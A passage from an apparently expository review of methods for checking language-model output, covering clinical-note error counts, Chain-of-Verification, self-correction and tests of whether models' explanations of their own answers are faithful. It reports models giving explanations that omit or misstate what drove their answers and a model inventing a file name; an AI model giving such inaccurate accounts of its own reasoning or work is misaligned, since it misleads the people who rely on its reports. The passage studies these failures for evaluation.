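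The drop from 4 to 1 could easily be chance. If the two prompts were equally good, each of the five major hallucinations would have been as likely to occur with one as with the other, like a coin toss. Of the 32 possible outcomes of five coin tosses, 12 are splits of 4 to 1 or 5 to 0 in either direction, so a difference at least this large would occur 38% of the time (p ≈ 0.38). If the team had annotated 100 notes per prompt and found 16 against 4, the probability would have been about 1%.

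The evidence on omissions is better. By the same calculation, a split as uneven as 24 to 10 would occur by chance about 2% of the time, and one as uneven as 114 to 74 less than 1% of the time. These percentages are somewhat too low because omissions are not independent. A note that skips one topic can omit several transcript sentences.

Even if the second prompt is better, we can't tell why from this comparison. Asgari and colleagues aimed to change one thing at a time, but here they changed the template, the role, the rule about causes and most of the style instructions together. The new rules on negative findings and allergies seem the most plausible reason for the drop in omissions, since earlier notes had left out details like "no allergies". The "life or death" warning evidently wasn't essential, because the prompt without it did no worse.

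The later rounds had a more convincing result. In Experiments 6, 9, 10 and 11, GPT-4 had to fill in a fixed set of fields for a patient-record system. Between Experiments 6 and 11, the developers added the style rules from Experiment 8, improved the descriptions of the fields and banned any extra headings.

| Experiment | Hallucinations | of which major | Omissions | of which major |
|---|---|---|---|---|
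| 3: structured prompt | 9 | 4 | 138 | 24 |
| 8: new template and style rules | 8 | 1 | 84 | 10 |
| 5: list of facts first | 54 | 25 | 235 | 47 |
| 6: fixed fields | 4 | not stated | 191 | 61 |
| 11: fixed fields, revised prompt | 3 | 2 | 54 | 0 |

A fall from 61 major omissions to none is far too large to be chance. But some overfitting is likely, because the developers revised their prompts after seeing the errors on the same kind of mock consultation, then picked Experiments 8 and 11 as the best. PriMock57 has 57 consultations and a round used only 25, so 32 would have been left for a final test.

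### Listing the facts first

In Experiment 5 the developers had GPT-4 break the transcript down into short separate facts, which the paper calls *atomisation*, and then write the note from those facts. Major hallucinations rose from 4 in Experiment 3 to 25, and minor ones from 5 to 29, even though a list of facts seems easier to organise than a rambling conversation. Major omissions roughly doubled, from 24 to 47. If the two methods were equally good, a split as uneven as 4 to 25 would occur about once in 10,000 comparisons. The team considered the notes too poor to be worth a safety assessment.

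Asgari and colleagues don't establish the cause. One likely explanation is that facts lose their context when a model extracts them into a list. Suppose a doctor asks about epilepsy in the family and the patient replies, "My brother, when he was little". If the list contains only "history of childhood epilepsy", the writing step may attribute the illness to the patient, and its output can't be checked against the conversation at that step. Anything missing from the list will also be missing from the note. Freeman and colleagues' project plans got worse for a similar reason when the writing step received extracted facts without the original request.

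The prompts for Experiments 3 and 5 also differed in other ways, so the extra step may not explain the whole increase. Still, the result is a good reason to measure the effect of a plausible improvement before adopting it.

### The trade-off between hallucinations and omissions

Each statement added to prevent an omission is another chance to get something wrong, so very short notes contain fewer hallucinations but leave out more. For example, the instruction to include all important negative findings should produce more correct entries such as "no fever", but also an occasional "no fever" for a patient who has a fever.

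Experiments 1 and 8 show this on a small scale. Experiment 1 used a prompt from Tortus AI's existing product. The prompt in Experiment 8 produced fewer major and minor omissions but slightly more hallucinations, most of them minor.

The study's averages suggest that this was a good exchange. Major omissions made up 17% of omitted sentences, while 0.65% of the sentences in the notes (84 of 12,999) contained a major hallucination. At those rates, adding one relevant fact to a note would remove about 26 times as much major error as it introduced. The real ratio is probably lower, because the facts a model leaves out may be less important or harder to state correctly than the ones it includes. Doctors are also less likely to read a long note carefully. But hallucinations would have to be much more harmful than omissions for a shorter note to be safer.

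The scoring rule affects this balance too. Vachhani and colleagues warn that developers who penalise every inference may end up with notes that match the transcript but leave out medically necessary conclusions.

The trade-off between hallucinations and omissions doesn't always hold. Experiment 5 made both worse, and the revisions leading to Experiment 11 cut omissions without adding hallucinations. *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar mixture in notes on the same mock consultations, most of them written by older, much weaker models. Longer notes had more incorrect statements (a correlation of 0.54), consistent with the trade-off, but they didn't have fewer omissions. Notes with many incorrect statements also tended to have more omissions (0.38), since a poor system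 can make both kinds of error. The trade-off matters mainly when a prompt is already good and the remaining question is how much the model should write.

### Comparison with doctors' own notes

Asgari and colleagues conclude that their best prompts produced fewer errors than human note-takers. The human figures come from Moramarco and colleagues, who had five GPs review other clinicians' notes and counted an average of 1.3 incorrect statements and 3.9 omissions per note. Experiment 8 averaged 0.3 hallucinations and 3.4 omissions per note, and Experiment 11 averaged 0.1 and 2.2.

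Different reviewers made these counts, following different rules. Moramarco's GPs listened to the recordings and wrote their own notes before reviewing anyone else's, which may have helped them notice more. Their agreement with each other was low, at 0.54 for the number of incorrect statements and 0.37 for omissions, where 1 is perfect and 0.667 is the usual minimum for acceptable agreement. When a lead clinician re-examined one human-written note, the supposed errors were found to be reasonable inferences.

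Experiment 17 is a fairer comparison, because the Tortus reviewers applied their own method to notes that clinicians had written from transcripts. The clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than GPT-4's but fewer omissions, which supports the claim for hallucinations and contradicts it for omissions.

All the authors worked for Tortus AI, which sells note-writing software and had an interest in a low error rate. The company's own senior clinicians settled the disputed labels, and judging which errors are major leaves room for bias. None of this shows that the counts are wrong, and the team did publish its failures along with its prompts.

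*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), an independent audit of newer products, tested three commercial scribes on 142 consultations, including all 57 from PriMock57. On those 57, 43.4% of the notes contained at least one error that a panel of language models confirmed. Two of the scribes invented physical examinations for telephone consultations, reporting what the patient had said as the doctor's observations. The prompt in Experiment 8 already had a rule against listing symptoms as examination findings.

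That percentage also depends on the reviewers. One model confirmed 9.3% of suspected errors when Fox and colleagues gave it a strict instruction, and 79.0% of the same errors when they gave it a lenient one. The audit therefore doesn't show that the 2026 scribes are worse than GPT-4 was in the Tortus study.

### The cost of repeating the loop

Doctors received £5 for each note they annotated. With two doctors per note, a round of 25 cost about £250 and all 18 rounds about £4,500. These figures exclude the senior clinicians' time and the training of annotators. The rate was also low for the job. A doctor who took 15 minutes to compare a 29-sentence note with a 110-sentence transcript would have earned £20 an hour, and at that pace the 18 rounds would have taken 225 hours of doctors' time. Moramarco and colleagues, who paid the standard GP rate, needed about 30 hours from each of their five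 reviewers.

The results apply to one version of one model, GPT-4-32k-0613. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company shut it down on 6 June 2025, 24 days after the journal published the article. OpenAI suggested GPT-4o as a replacement, but a prompt tuned to one model's mistakes may not suit another. A rule that prevented frequent omissions in GPT-4 may be unnecessary in GPT-4o, or may add errors by making the notes longer.

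A company that switches to a new model could test its current prompt and a simple baseline on fresh consultations instead of repeating all 18 rounds. With 100 notes per prompt and two doctors checking each note at £5 per review, this would cost £2,000 and give a much better estimate of the rate of major errors than any single round in the original study.

Automating the work would be cheaper still, and Asgari and colleagues suggest using language models as judges while clinicians inspect a sample. This looks promising for hallucinations, but less so for omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), Fox, Markham and colleagues tested eight judge designs on pairs of notes that were identical except for one planted error. The judges scored the flawed note lower in 79–94% of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration, but in only 50–63% when it was an omission (guessing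 would give 50%).

Judges were better at detecting omissions when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, although a list of facts had made GPT-4's writing worse. The more sensitive of two such methods still flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, and it wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. In the Tortus study, 77% of the major errors were omissions, so doctors would still have to look for most of the serious mistakes themselves.

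## Chain-of-Verification: a model questions its own draft

At Tortus, doctors found the errors and developers changed the prompt in response. A cheaper option is to have the model look for errors itself before anyone reads the text. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) proposed doing this with prompts alone in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*. In Chain-of-Verification (CoVe), a model writes questions about its own draft, answers them and revises the draft to match the answers.

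The original method checks the draft only against what the model retained from training, without a source text, search engine or retraining. It therefore works only if the model answers short questions more accurately than it writes long texts.

### The four steps

The paper's main example is a request to name some politicians who were born in New York City.

1. **Draft.** The model lists Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump, Michael Bloomberg and others.
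2. **Write checking questions.** The model reads the request and the draft, and writes "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" and a similar question for each of the others.
3. **Answer them.** It answers Chicago for Clinton, Queens in New York City for Trump, and Boston for Bloomberg.
4. **Revise.** With the draft and the answers in the prompt, the model writes a new list. Clinton and Bloomberg are gone, Trump remains, and the list also includes Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

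In the last step, the prompt presents the answers as coming "from another source", although the same model wrote them. Worked examples in the prompt show the model how to keep only what the draft and the answers agree on.

The procedure is the same for an explanation, but the questions vary more. If a draft says that one dose of aspirin affects clotting for a week, the model might generate the question "How long does one dose of aspirin affect clotting?" Every question starts from something in the draft, so the procedure doesn't check for omissions.

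### Why the model shouldn't see its draft

Dhuliawala and colleagues tried four versions, which differ mainly in what the model's context contains while it answers the questions. The scores below are for short biographies written by Llama 65B, an open model from early 2023. Each score is the percentage of facts that Wikipedia supports, according to an automatic version of FActScore.

| Version | What the model sees when answering | Prompts for *n* questions | Score | Facts per biography |
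|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | – | 1 | 55.9 | 16.6 |
| Joint | the draft and all the questions | 3 | 60.8 | 12.8 |
| Two-step | all the questions | 4 | not tested | not tested |
| Factored | one question | *n* + 3 | 63.7 | 11.7 |
| Factor-and-revise | one question | 2*n* + 3 | 71.4 | 12.3 |

Factor-and-revise adds a separate prompt for each question, in which the model compares its answer with the draft and labels the original fact consistent, partially consistent or inconsistent. A draft with ten questions therefore takes 23 prompts, though many can run at the same time.

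Hiding the draft should help because a language model tends to repeat what is already in its prompt. This is useful when the prompt contains a reliable leaflet, but here it makes the model more likely to repeat an error. If the draft lists Bloomberg as a native New Yorker, "New York" becomes a more probable answer to the question about his birthplace. Without the draft in its prompt, the model has to generate the birthplace again instead of copying it.

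The model may still answer a verification question incorrectly. If it has learned a false birthplace, it will probably give that birthplace in both the draft and the check, and the agreement will look like confirmation. Hintsanen's filter, which accepted answers that the model gave repeatedly, had the same weakness.

A verification question can also contain the error. ChatGPT correctly answered Washington, D.C., when asked where John F. Kennedy Jr. was born. When asked whether he was born in Boston, it said yes, then named the Washington hospital where he was born. On a set of difficult list questions, 22% of the final answers were correct with open verification questions and 19% with yes/no ones.

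### The 2023 results

The simpler list test had 56 questions such as "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?" On average, Llama 65B's drafts contained 0.59 correct names and 2.95 wrong ones, so only 17% were correct. The two-step version did best, with 0.38 correct names and 0.68 wrong ones. It reduced the wrong names by 77% but also the correct ones by 36%, and 64% of the remaining names were still wrong.

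The model answered about 70% of the individual checking questions correctly. This fits the result, since a checker with that accuracy will catch most of the wrong names but also remove a good number of right ones. The 70% isn't directly comparable with the 17%, which is the share of listed people who belonged on the list.

The trade-off was better for the biographies. Multiplying the scores by the number of facts gives roughly 9.3 correct and 7.3 wrong facts per draft, and 8.8 correct and 3.5 wrong facts after factor-and-revise. Factor-and-revise therefore removed about half the wrong facts and lost about half a correct fact per biography.

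These figures are mainly of historical interest because Llama 65B had not been trained to follow instructions and much stronger models are now available. The tests also compared CoVe with single drafts, not with other methods that use the same number of prompts.

### Self-Refine

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler loop. The model writes a draft, criticises it and rewrites it, for up to four rounds. The draft stays in the model's context throughout, along with all its earlier attempts and criticisms. The prompts ask for specific criticism that the model can act on, such as "this code is slow because it uses a loop", followed by a better formula.

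This worked well for qualities that are visible in the text. In a dialogue task, evaluators preferred GPT-4's refined replies to its first replies 74.6% of the time. In mathematics, however, GPT-4's accuracy rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the maths answers was that everything looked good. When an outside source indicated which answers were wrong, the gains were above 5%, so the main difficulty was finding the errors. A made-up date in an explanation is more like a maths error than a dull reply, because nothing in the sentence shows that the date is wrong.

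Even some of the visible improvements could be achieved with a better first prompt alone. On a task that required writing text containing up to 30 given words, Self-Refine raised the share of words included from 44% to 67%. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) put fuller instructions in the first prompt and got 81.8% without any refinement. Adding Self-Refine then lowered the result to 75.1%.

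### Breaking correct answers

Any system that revises its answers can introduce errors as well as remove them. Suppose a share *a* of the first answers is right, and revision repairs a share *r* of the wrong ones but breaks a share *b* of the right ones. Accuracy afterwards is

$$a(1-b) + (1-a)r$$

which is an improvement only if $(1-a)r > ab$. If half the answers are right to begin with, the repair rate only has to exceed the breakage rate. If 95% are right, it has to be more than 19 times as high.

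When Huang and colleagues asked models to review their answers and try again without outside help, the models replaced correct answers with wrong ones more often than they fixed mistakes. GPT-4's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, probably because the wrong options were plausible enough to make it switch from a right answer. Earlier studies had reported gains partly because they used the answer key to decide when to stop, which prevented the model from changing correct answers.

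They also tested the objection about extra computation, using a related method in which copies of GPT-3.5 debate each other. With nine responses per problem, debate scored 83.0% on the maths problems, while a majority vote among nine independent answers scored 88.2%.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, reviewed the field and found no convincing case of a prompted model correcting itself on general tasks. They treat CoVe as an exception because a list splits into items that are easier to check than to produce. An explanation is harder to split this way. Someone can check "platelets cannot make new enzyme" on its own, but checking whether that is why the effect lasts a week requires considering several claims together.

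Newer models do better at self-correction. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models, and on average self-correction improved the results on every benchmark. The gains were largest on logic puzzles whose solutions are easy to check, where Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 75.6% to 93.6% without changing any correct answers to wrong ones.

Models still often changed right answers to wrong ones when checking was hard. On expert-level multiple-choice questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 16% of its wrong answers and spoiled 27% of its right ones. Its accuracy still rose from 34.2% to 35.4% because it started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones, though a gain that small could be chance. The title of Huang and colleagues' paper is therefore too pessimistic for 2026, but Stav and colleagues did not test summaries or other long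 texts.

### The wording of the check

Reasonable checking prompts can differ in how well they work. In *When to Rethink*, Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) varied only the checking prompt for a small model that answers questions about pictures. On one set of questions, accuracy ranged from 47.2% to 52.4% across five direct instructions to judge the answer, and the best instruction for one set was not the best for another.

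Having the model write its own checking questions, as in CoVe, did not help, probably because a weak model also makes mistakes in the questions and their answers. On questions about tables, the direct instructions gave 55.0% to 57.0%, while one self-written question gave 53.7% and three gave 51.4%. Unlike in the original CoVe, the model finished with a yes/no verdict on its whole answer, so this test doesn't show that a strong model should ask fewer questions.

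The wording of a prompt can also determine whether a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) had small models judge their own answers to questions about common misconceptions. With one prompt, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one 62.0% of the time. With another, it did so 54.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. TinyLlama's figure with the second prompt was 36.3%, so it was usually more confident in its wrong answers.

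Telling a model to check can also have side effects. In *AfriSyCo* (2026), telling models to "verify independently" made them less likely on average to choose the answer a prompt was steering them towards. But it nearly doubled the extra effect of assertive phrasing, from 20.5 to 40.2 percentage points.

Requiring the model to justify any change is a sensible precaution. *Self-Verification is All You Need To Pass The Japanese Bar Examination* (2026) describes a checking prompt that tells the model to keep its answer unless it finds a clear inconsistency, and calls this crucial for preventing needless corrections. A developer can also count revisions, since a model that changes almost everything probably isn't finding errors. In a word game that Stav and colleagues used, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced about 99% of its clues when asked to reconsider, and its score fell.

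### Facts the model holds but misses

CoVe can't supply a fact that the model never learned. How much this matters depends on how many errors come from missing knowledge rather than poor recall.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article up to the point where the fact appears and had it continue the text. To test recall, they asked direct questions without the article. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% when they answered immediately.

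The model had the most trouble recalling obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-read articles, close to the 99.5% it had stored from the most-read ones. But it could recall only 63.3% of the stored obscure facts, compared with 84.6% of the stored popular ones.

Reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but missed, and only 5–20% of those they had not stored. Calderon and colleagues didn't test CoVe, but a separate short question gives the model a similar second chance to recall a fact. CoVe should therefore help when the model has stored the fact but missed it in the first draft, provided that the question is open and the draft has enough errors for the corrections to outweigh any correct claims that CoVe makes wrong. It probably adds less to models that already reason before they answer, since the share of unrecalled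 facts fell to 11–12% with reasoning.

Recognising a fact may also be easier than recalling it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts, and the models consistently learned to judge a statement before they could produce the answer themselves. This seems to favour yes/no questions. However, when the team later trained the models on a changed answer, the models gave the new answer to an open question but accepted both the old and the new one in yes/no questions. A model could thus write the current dose of a drug and still approve the outdated one, which is another reason to ask "What is the dose?" instead of "Is the dose 50 mg?"

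Recognition doesn't always have the advantage either. *Mind the Gap* (2024) lists trivia among the tasks on which the Qwen-2 models it tested could not improve their own answers. Finding the error seems to be the hard part in specialist subjects too, and the subtitle of *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) is "detection is the bottleneck".

### Answering from documents

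If the model lacks the fact, it can answer the checking questions from retrieved documents. Joseph (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describes CoVe-RAG+, a system for engineers that does this. It finds relevant standards and design files, drafts an answer from them, then writes a question about each claim in the draft and answers it from the same documents. If its confidence in an answer is low, it searches for more documents and tries again. It flags for the user any claims it still can't verify.

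The design is sensible, but the evidence for it is weak. Joseph reports FActScores of 55.9, 60.8 and 71.4 for three systems. The same three scores appear in Dhuliawala and colleagues' biography test, which used a different task and different methods.

A fair test would also give the model the documents for its first draft, as CoVe-RAG+ does. Kamoi and colleagues point out that some earlier systems searched the web only when checking. The documents alone could have produced those systems' gains, without a second step.

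### Training a model to check itself

Developers can also train a model to check its own answers. Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, built training examples in which a model answers a question, answers a related checking question without seeing its first answer, and then answers the original question again. Each example ends with the answer if the two attempts agree and with a refusal if they don't. Training skips the passages that contain false answers so that the model doesn't learn them.

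On trivia questions, the training cut the wrong answers of Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, from 22.0% to 9.7%, while its right answers fell only from 77.0% to 74.3%. Sampling several answers and declining when they disagree requires no training and did almost as well on this model, with 11.3% wrong and 74.0% right. On Llama 3.1 8B, the sampling method declined much more often than the trained model, with 2.1% wrong and 58.4% right, compared with 10.1% and 75.0%. Both methods withhold doubtful answers instead of correcting them.

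Zhu and colleagues also trained their picture models, in this case to judge each answer from five perspectives. Each model reconsiders an answer only if the answer's average score is below a threshold, so it doesn't needlessly revise answers it rates highly.

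## Explanations of a model's own reasoning: tests of faithfulness and of logic

Chain-of-Verification checks claims about the world. Checking a model's explanation of how it reached its own answer also requires testing whether the explanation identifies what actually led to the answer and whether its steps follow logically.

In the earlier exam example, a professor's remark in the prompt made a model pick option C. Suppose the model explains, "The professor favours C, so C is correct." This is faithful, because deleting the remark changes the answer, but the conclusion doesn't follow, since professors can be wrong. Suppose instead it writes, "This drug narrows the airways of people with asthma. The patient has asthma. So the drug will narrow the patient's airways." The logic is valid, but the explanation is unfaithful because it leaves out the remark that decided the answer.

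Researchers can check an explanation's logic from its text alone, but to test its faithfulness they have to change the model's input and see whether the answer changes too.

### Rewriting an explanation around the important words

In *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Wang and Atanasova (2025) describe SR-NLE, a loop of prompts meant to make explanations more faithful. It resembles Self-Refine, but the model rewrites only its explanation, not its answer.

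1. **Answer.** The model answers a question without explaining.
2. **Explanation.** A second prompt contains the question and the answer, and asks for an explanation, ideally in two short sentences.
3. **Feedback.** The model receives either a criticism of the explanation or a list of important words.
4. **Refinement.** The model rewrites the explanation, or repeats it if nothing needs to change.

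The last two steps run up to three times. With plain-language feedback, the model writes the criticism itself. It is prompted to judge whether the explanation reflects its "actual reasoning" and whether any key factors are missing. But its only inputs are the question, its answer and its explanation, so the criticism may be as made up as the explanation.

Important-word feedback lists the five words in the question that mattered most for the answer. Wang and Atanasova tried three ways of choosing them. The simplest is to prompt the model to rate each word's importance. In the second, a program averages the *attention* weights in the model's last layer. These weights determine how much the model draws on each earlier word when it produces the next one.

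The third method, integrated gradients, measures how sensitive the answer is to each word. The model represents words as lists of numbers. Starting from a neutral input $x'$, a program moves in small steps towards the real input $x$ and adds up the effect of each number on the model's score $F$ for its answer:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

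Wang and Atanasova used 500 or 1,000 steps, depending on the model, which makes this much slower than a prompt.

### The inserted-word test

To measure faithfulness, the team had GPT-4o insert a random adjective or adverb into each question. One task asks which of two sentences violates common sense, "He put an elephant in the fridge" or "He put a turkey in the fridge". Suppose the second becomes "He put a burning turkey in the fridge" and the model switches its answer to the turkey. The new explanation counts as unfaithful if it doesn't contain the word "burning", for example if it says only that turkeys spoil quickly.

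The unfaithfulness rate is the share of explanations that leave out the inserted word, among cases where the insertion changed the answer. The test used 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, with 20 altered versions of every question. Between 2% and 15% of the insertions changed the answer, depending on the model and the dataset.

The table gives average unfaithfulness rates for four small open models (Falcon 3, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen 2.5, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters) after three rounds. ComVE contains the pairs of sentences, ECQA has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and in e-SNLI the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

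| Method | ComVE | ECQA | e-SNLI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First explanation | 70.7% | 47.8% | 46.0% | 54.8% |
| Most typical of 20 explanations | 66.9% | 44.8% | 37.5% | 49.7% |
| Plain-language feedback | 61.9% | 43.3% | 37.6% | 47.6% |
| Important words, prompted | 51.2% | 30.4% | 30.1% | 37.2% |
| Important words, attention | 50.5% | 29.9% | 27.7% | 36.0% |
| Important words, gradients | 50.6% | 30.0% | 28.4% | 36.3% |

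With the attention-based list, each model's average rate fell by 17 to 23 percentage points. Most of the improvement came in the first round, which brought the overall average down to 38.5%. Plain-language feedback lowered the rate much less, and for Falcon on e-SNLI it raised it slightly.

An explanation can easily pass this test without being faithful, because the program only checks for the inserted word. An explanation that quoted the whole question would always pass. Important-word feedback pushes the model to use more words from the question, which may account for some of the improvement. Unfaithfulness kept falling as the list of important words grew from one to nine, which is consistent with this explanation. Length can't be the whole reason, since plain-language feedback produced the longest explanations.

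Wang and Atanasova take the good result for the prompted list as a sign that models can identify what matters to their own answers. The models may be able to do this, but any sensible list of nouns and verbs might have worked nearly as well. Giving the model five random words from the question would help settle this.

A better score would also penalise mentions of words that had no influence. Suppose inserting a word changes the answer in 10 of 100 cases, and the explanations mention the inserted word in 8 of those 10 and in 72 of the other 90. The unfaithfulness rate is 20%, but the model mentions the word 80% of the time whether or not it mattered, so the correlation between influence and mention is zero. If it mentioned the word in only 9 of the other 90 cases, the correlation would be 0.56. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) applies this standard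 during training by rewarding explanations that mention an inserted factor if and only if it changed the answer.

Randomness is another problem. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing faithfulness tests don't suit self-explanations, partly because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If an answer changes after an insertion, it might have changed without the insertion too. Wang and Atanasova removed most of this randomness by having the models always pick the most probable next word. But when two answers are almost equally probable, an irrelevant edit can still change which one the model gives.

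### Finding causes in ordinary conversations

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIVE, a system that searches responses to real user prompts for surprising behaviour. An AI agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to find the cause. To account for randomness, the researchers collected 30 responses to each version of a prompt and compared how often the behaviour occurred.

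In one case, Gemma 3 27B was explaining code that contained the function `randomNum(max, min)`, which picks a whole number from 0 to one less than its first input, then adds the second. `randomNum(10, 2)` therefore returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the inputs `a` and `b`, the error occurred in 1 of 30. A code comment explaining what the inputs did barely helped, and Gemma still got the range wrong about 73% of the time. The names "max" and "min" evidently caused the error, even though Gemma traced each step of the calculation correctly.

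In another investigation, a model invented a file name when calling a tool because its system prompt told it to respond with "NO other text". Without that rule, the model pointed out that the file was missing. The rule left the model no acceptable way to report the problem, so it had the opposite effect of permission to write "unknown".

An investigation costs about $1–2, which is cheap enough for a developer who wants to understand a recurring error but too expensive for checking every explanation. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that the agent's written conclusions can be partly wrong, so they use only the measured effects of the edits as ground truth.

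### Using explanations to predict behaviour

An explanation that identifies what drives a model's answers should help someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

In one task, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model, the predictor, sees that answer along with the description of another patient who differs in one or two respects, such as age. It predicts what the first model will decide about the other patient, once without the explanation and once with it. If $A_0$ is the predictor's accuracy without explanations and $A_1$ its accuracy with them, the gain is

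$$\text{gain} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

The gain is the share of the predictor's errors that the explanations eliminate. If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for instance, the gain is 30%. The similar cases came from real datasets, because random insertions can produce text that is irrelevant or unlike a model's usual input.

Across 7,000 pairs of cases and five predictors, explanations from every model helped the predictors, with gains of 11% to 37%. The gain was largest for diabetes diagnoses (42.8%) and smallest for moral dilemmas (6.0%). Even perfect explanations would leave some errors, because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated that the highest possible gain for Qwen3-32B was 77.8%, compared with the 35.6% they measured.

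For 5–15% of the pairs, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one such pair, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, and explained that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the team swapped the genders, GPT-5.2 swerved into the men.

### Does a model know more about itself than an outsider does?

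An explanation might help a predictor simply because it contains sensible reasoning about the task. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations helped more in all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with other models', so roughly nine-tenths of the benefit didn't require self-knowledge.

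Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to predict whether an edit would change a model's behaviour. After training on the same data, each model predicted its own behaviour no better than the other model did. This doesn't contradict Mayne and colleagues' result, since the models were smaller and the task was to answer yes or no rather than write an explanation. If models have special access to their own reasoning, its effect seems small.

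Tools that interpret a model's internal activity didn't help either. Karvonen and colleagues gave the output of three such tools to a strong predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, and its predictions were no better than with the transcript alone. The output usually described both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never described one as causing the other.

The format of an explanation matters more. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had GPT-5-mini predict how three small models would answer a second question about the same passage. A list of the most important words changed GPT-5-mini's accuracy by −1.1 to 0.6 percentage points. The most important sentence added 9.9 to 16.9 points, and the model's step-by-step reasoning added 18.4 to 24.0. Explanations written after the answer, the kind SR-NLE rewrites, added only 2.8 to 4.5. These results suggest that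 mentioning the right words may not tell a reader much, though they don't test SR-NLE directly, because it works the important words into sentences.

Even the large gain from step-by-step reasoning was mostly not specific to the model that wrote the reasoning. Llama's reasoning added 24.0 points when GPT-5-mini used it to predict Llama's own answers, and 18.2 points on average when GPT-5-mini used it to predict the other models' answers.

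The choice of test questions affects the results too. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used yes/no questions and found that step-by-step reasoning was no more useful than an explanation written afterwards. Both kinds improved a weak judge's accuracy by about 30 points and a stronger judge's by about 15, while 28 human participants improved by only 2 points.

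Prompts alone probably won't make self-explanations reliable. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) studied models that decide whether two database records describe the same thing. It found that the models' explanations were relatively unfaithful and that different prompting strategies did not fully solve the problem.

Training has also had mixed results. Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models on CHIVE's explanations, then asked them why they had given answers that agreed with a hint in the prompt. The larger model's accuracy at judging whether the hint had caused its answer rose from 59% to 68%, but the smaller model's did not improve. On other behaviours, the trained models' explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

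### Early checks with a theorem prover

A program can translate the steps of an explanation into formal logic to check whether they follow. *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2024) does this with Isabelle, a program that checks proofs.

Explanation-Refiner starts with a statement, a conclusion and an explanation that should connect them. For example, the statement might be "A smiling woman is playing the violin", the conclusion that a woman is playing an instrument, and the explanation that a violin is an instrument. A language model translates the sentences into logic and drafts a proof, which the theorem prover Isabelle checks. If Isabelle rejects a step, the model receives the error and rewrites the explanation, up to ten times.

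With GPT-4, the share of explanations that Isabelle accepted rose from 36% to 84% on e-SNLI, where each explanation is a single sentence. It rose from 12% to 55% on QASC, where explanations usually have two sentences, and from 2% to 37% on WorldTree, where they have up to 16. Many of the original human-written explanations failed because their translations contained syntax errors, so the low starting figures don't mean that most of them were illogical. When GPT-4 did the translation for Llama 2 70B, a weaker model, the share of e-SNLI explanations that Llama successfully refined rose from 7% to 65%.

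*Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (2025) presents a later system that analyses each sentence's grammar before translating it. The system needed 31% to 59% fewer model calls than Explanation-Refiner to finish refining an explanation.

### VeriCoT: making the premises explicit

Explanation-Refiner checks an explanation of a given conclusion. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, extended the idea to a model's *chain of thought*, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before its answer. VeriCoT processes one step at a time:

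1. A language model translates the step into a logical formula.
2. A solver, a program called Z3, checks whether the formula contradicts anything established so far.
3. If there is no contradiction, the solver checks whether the formula follows from what is established.
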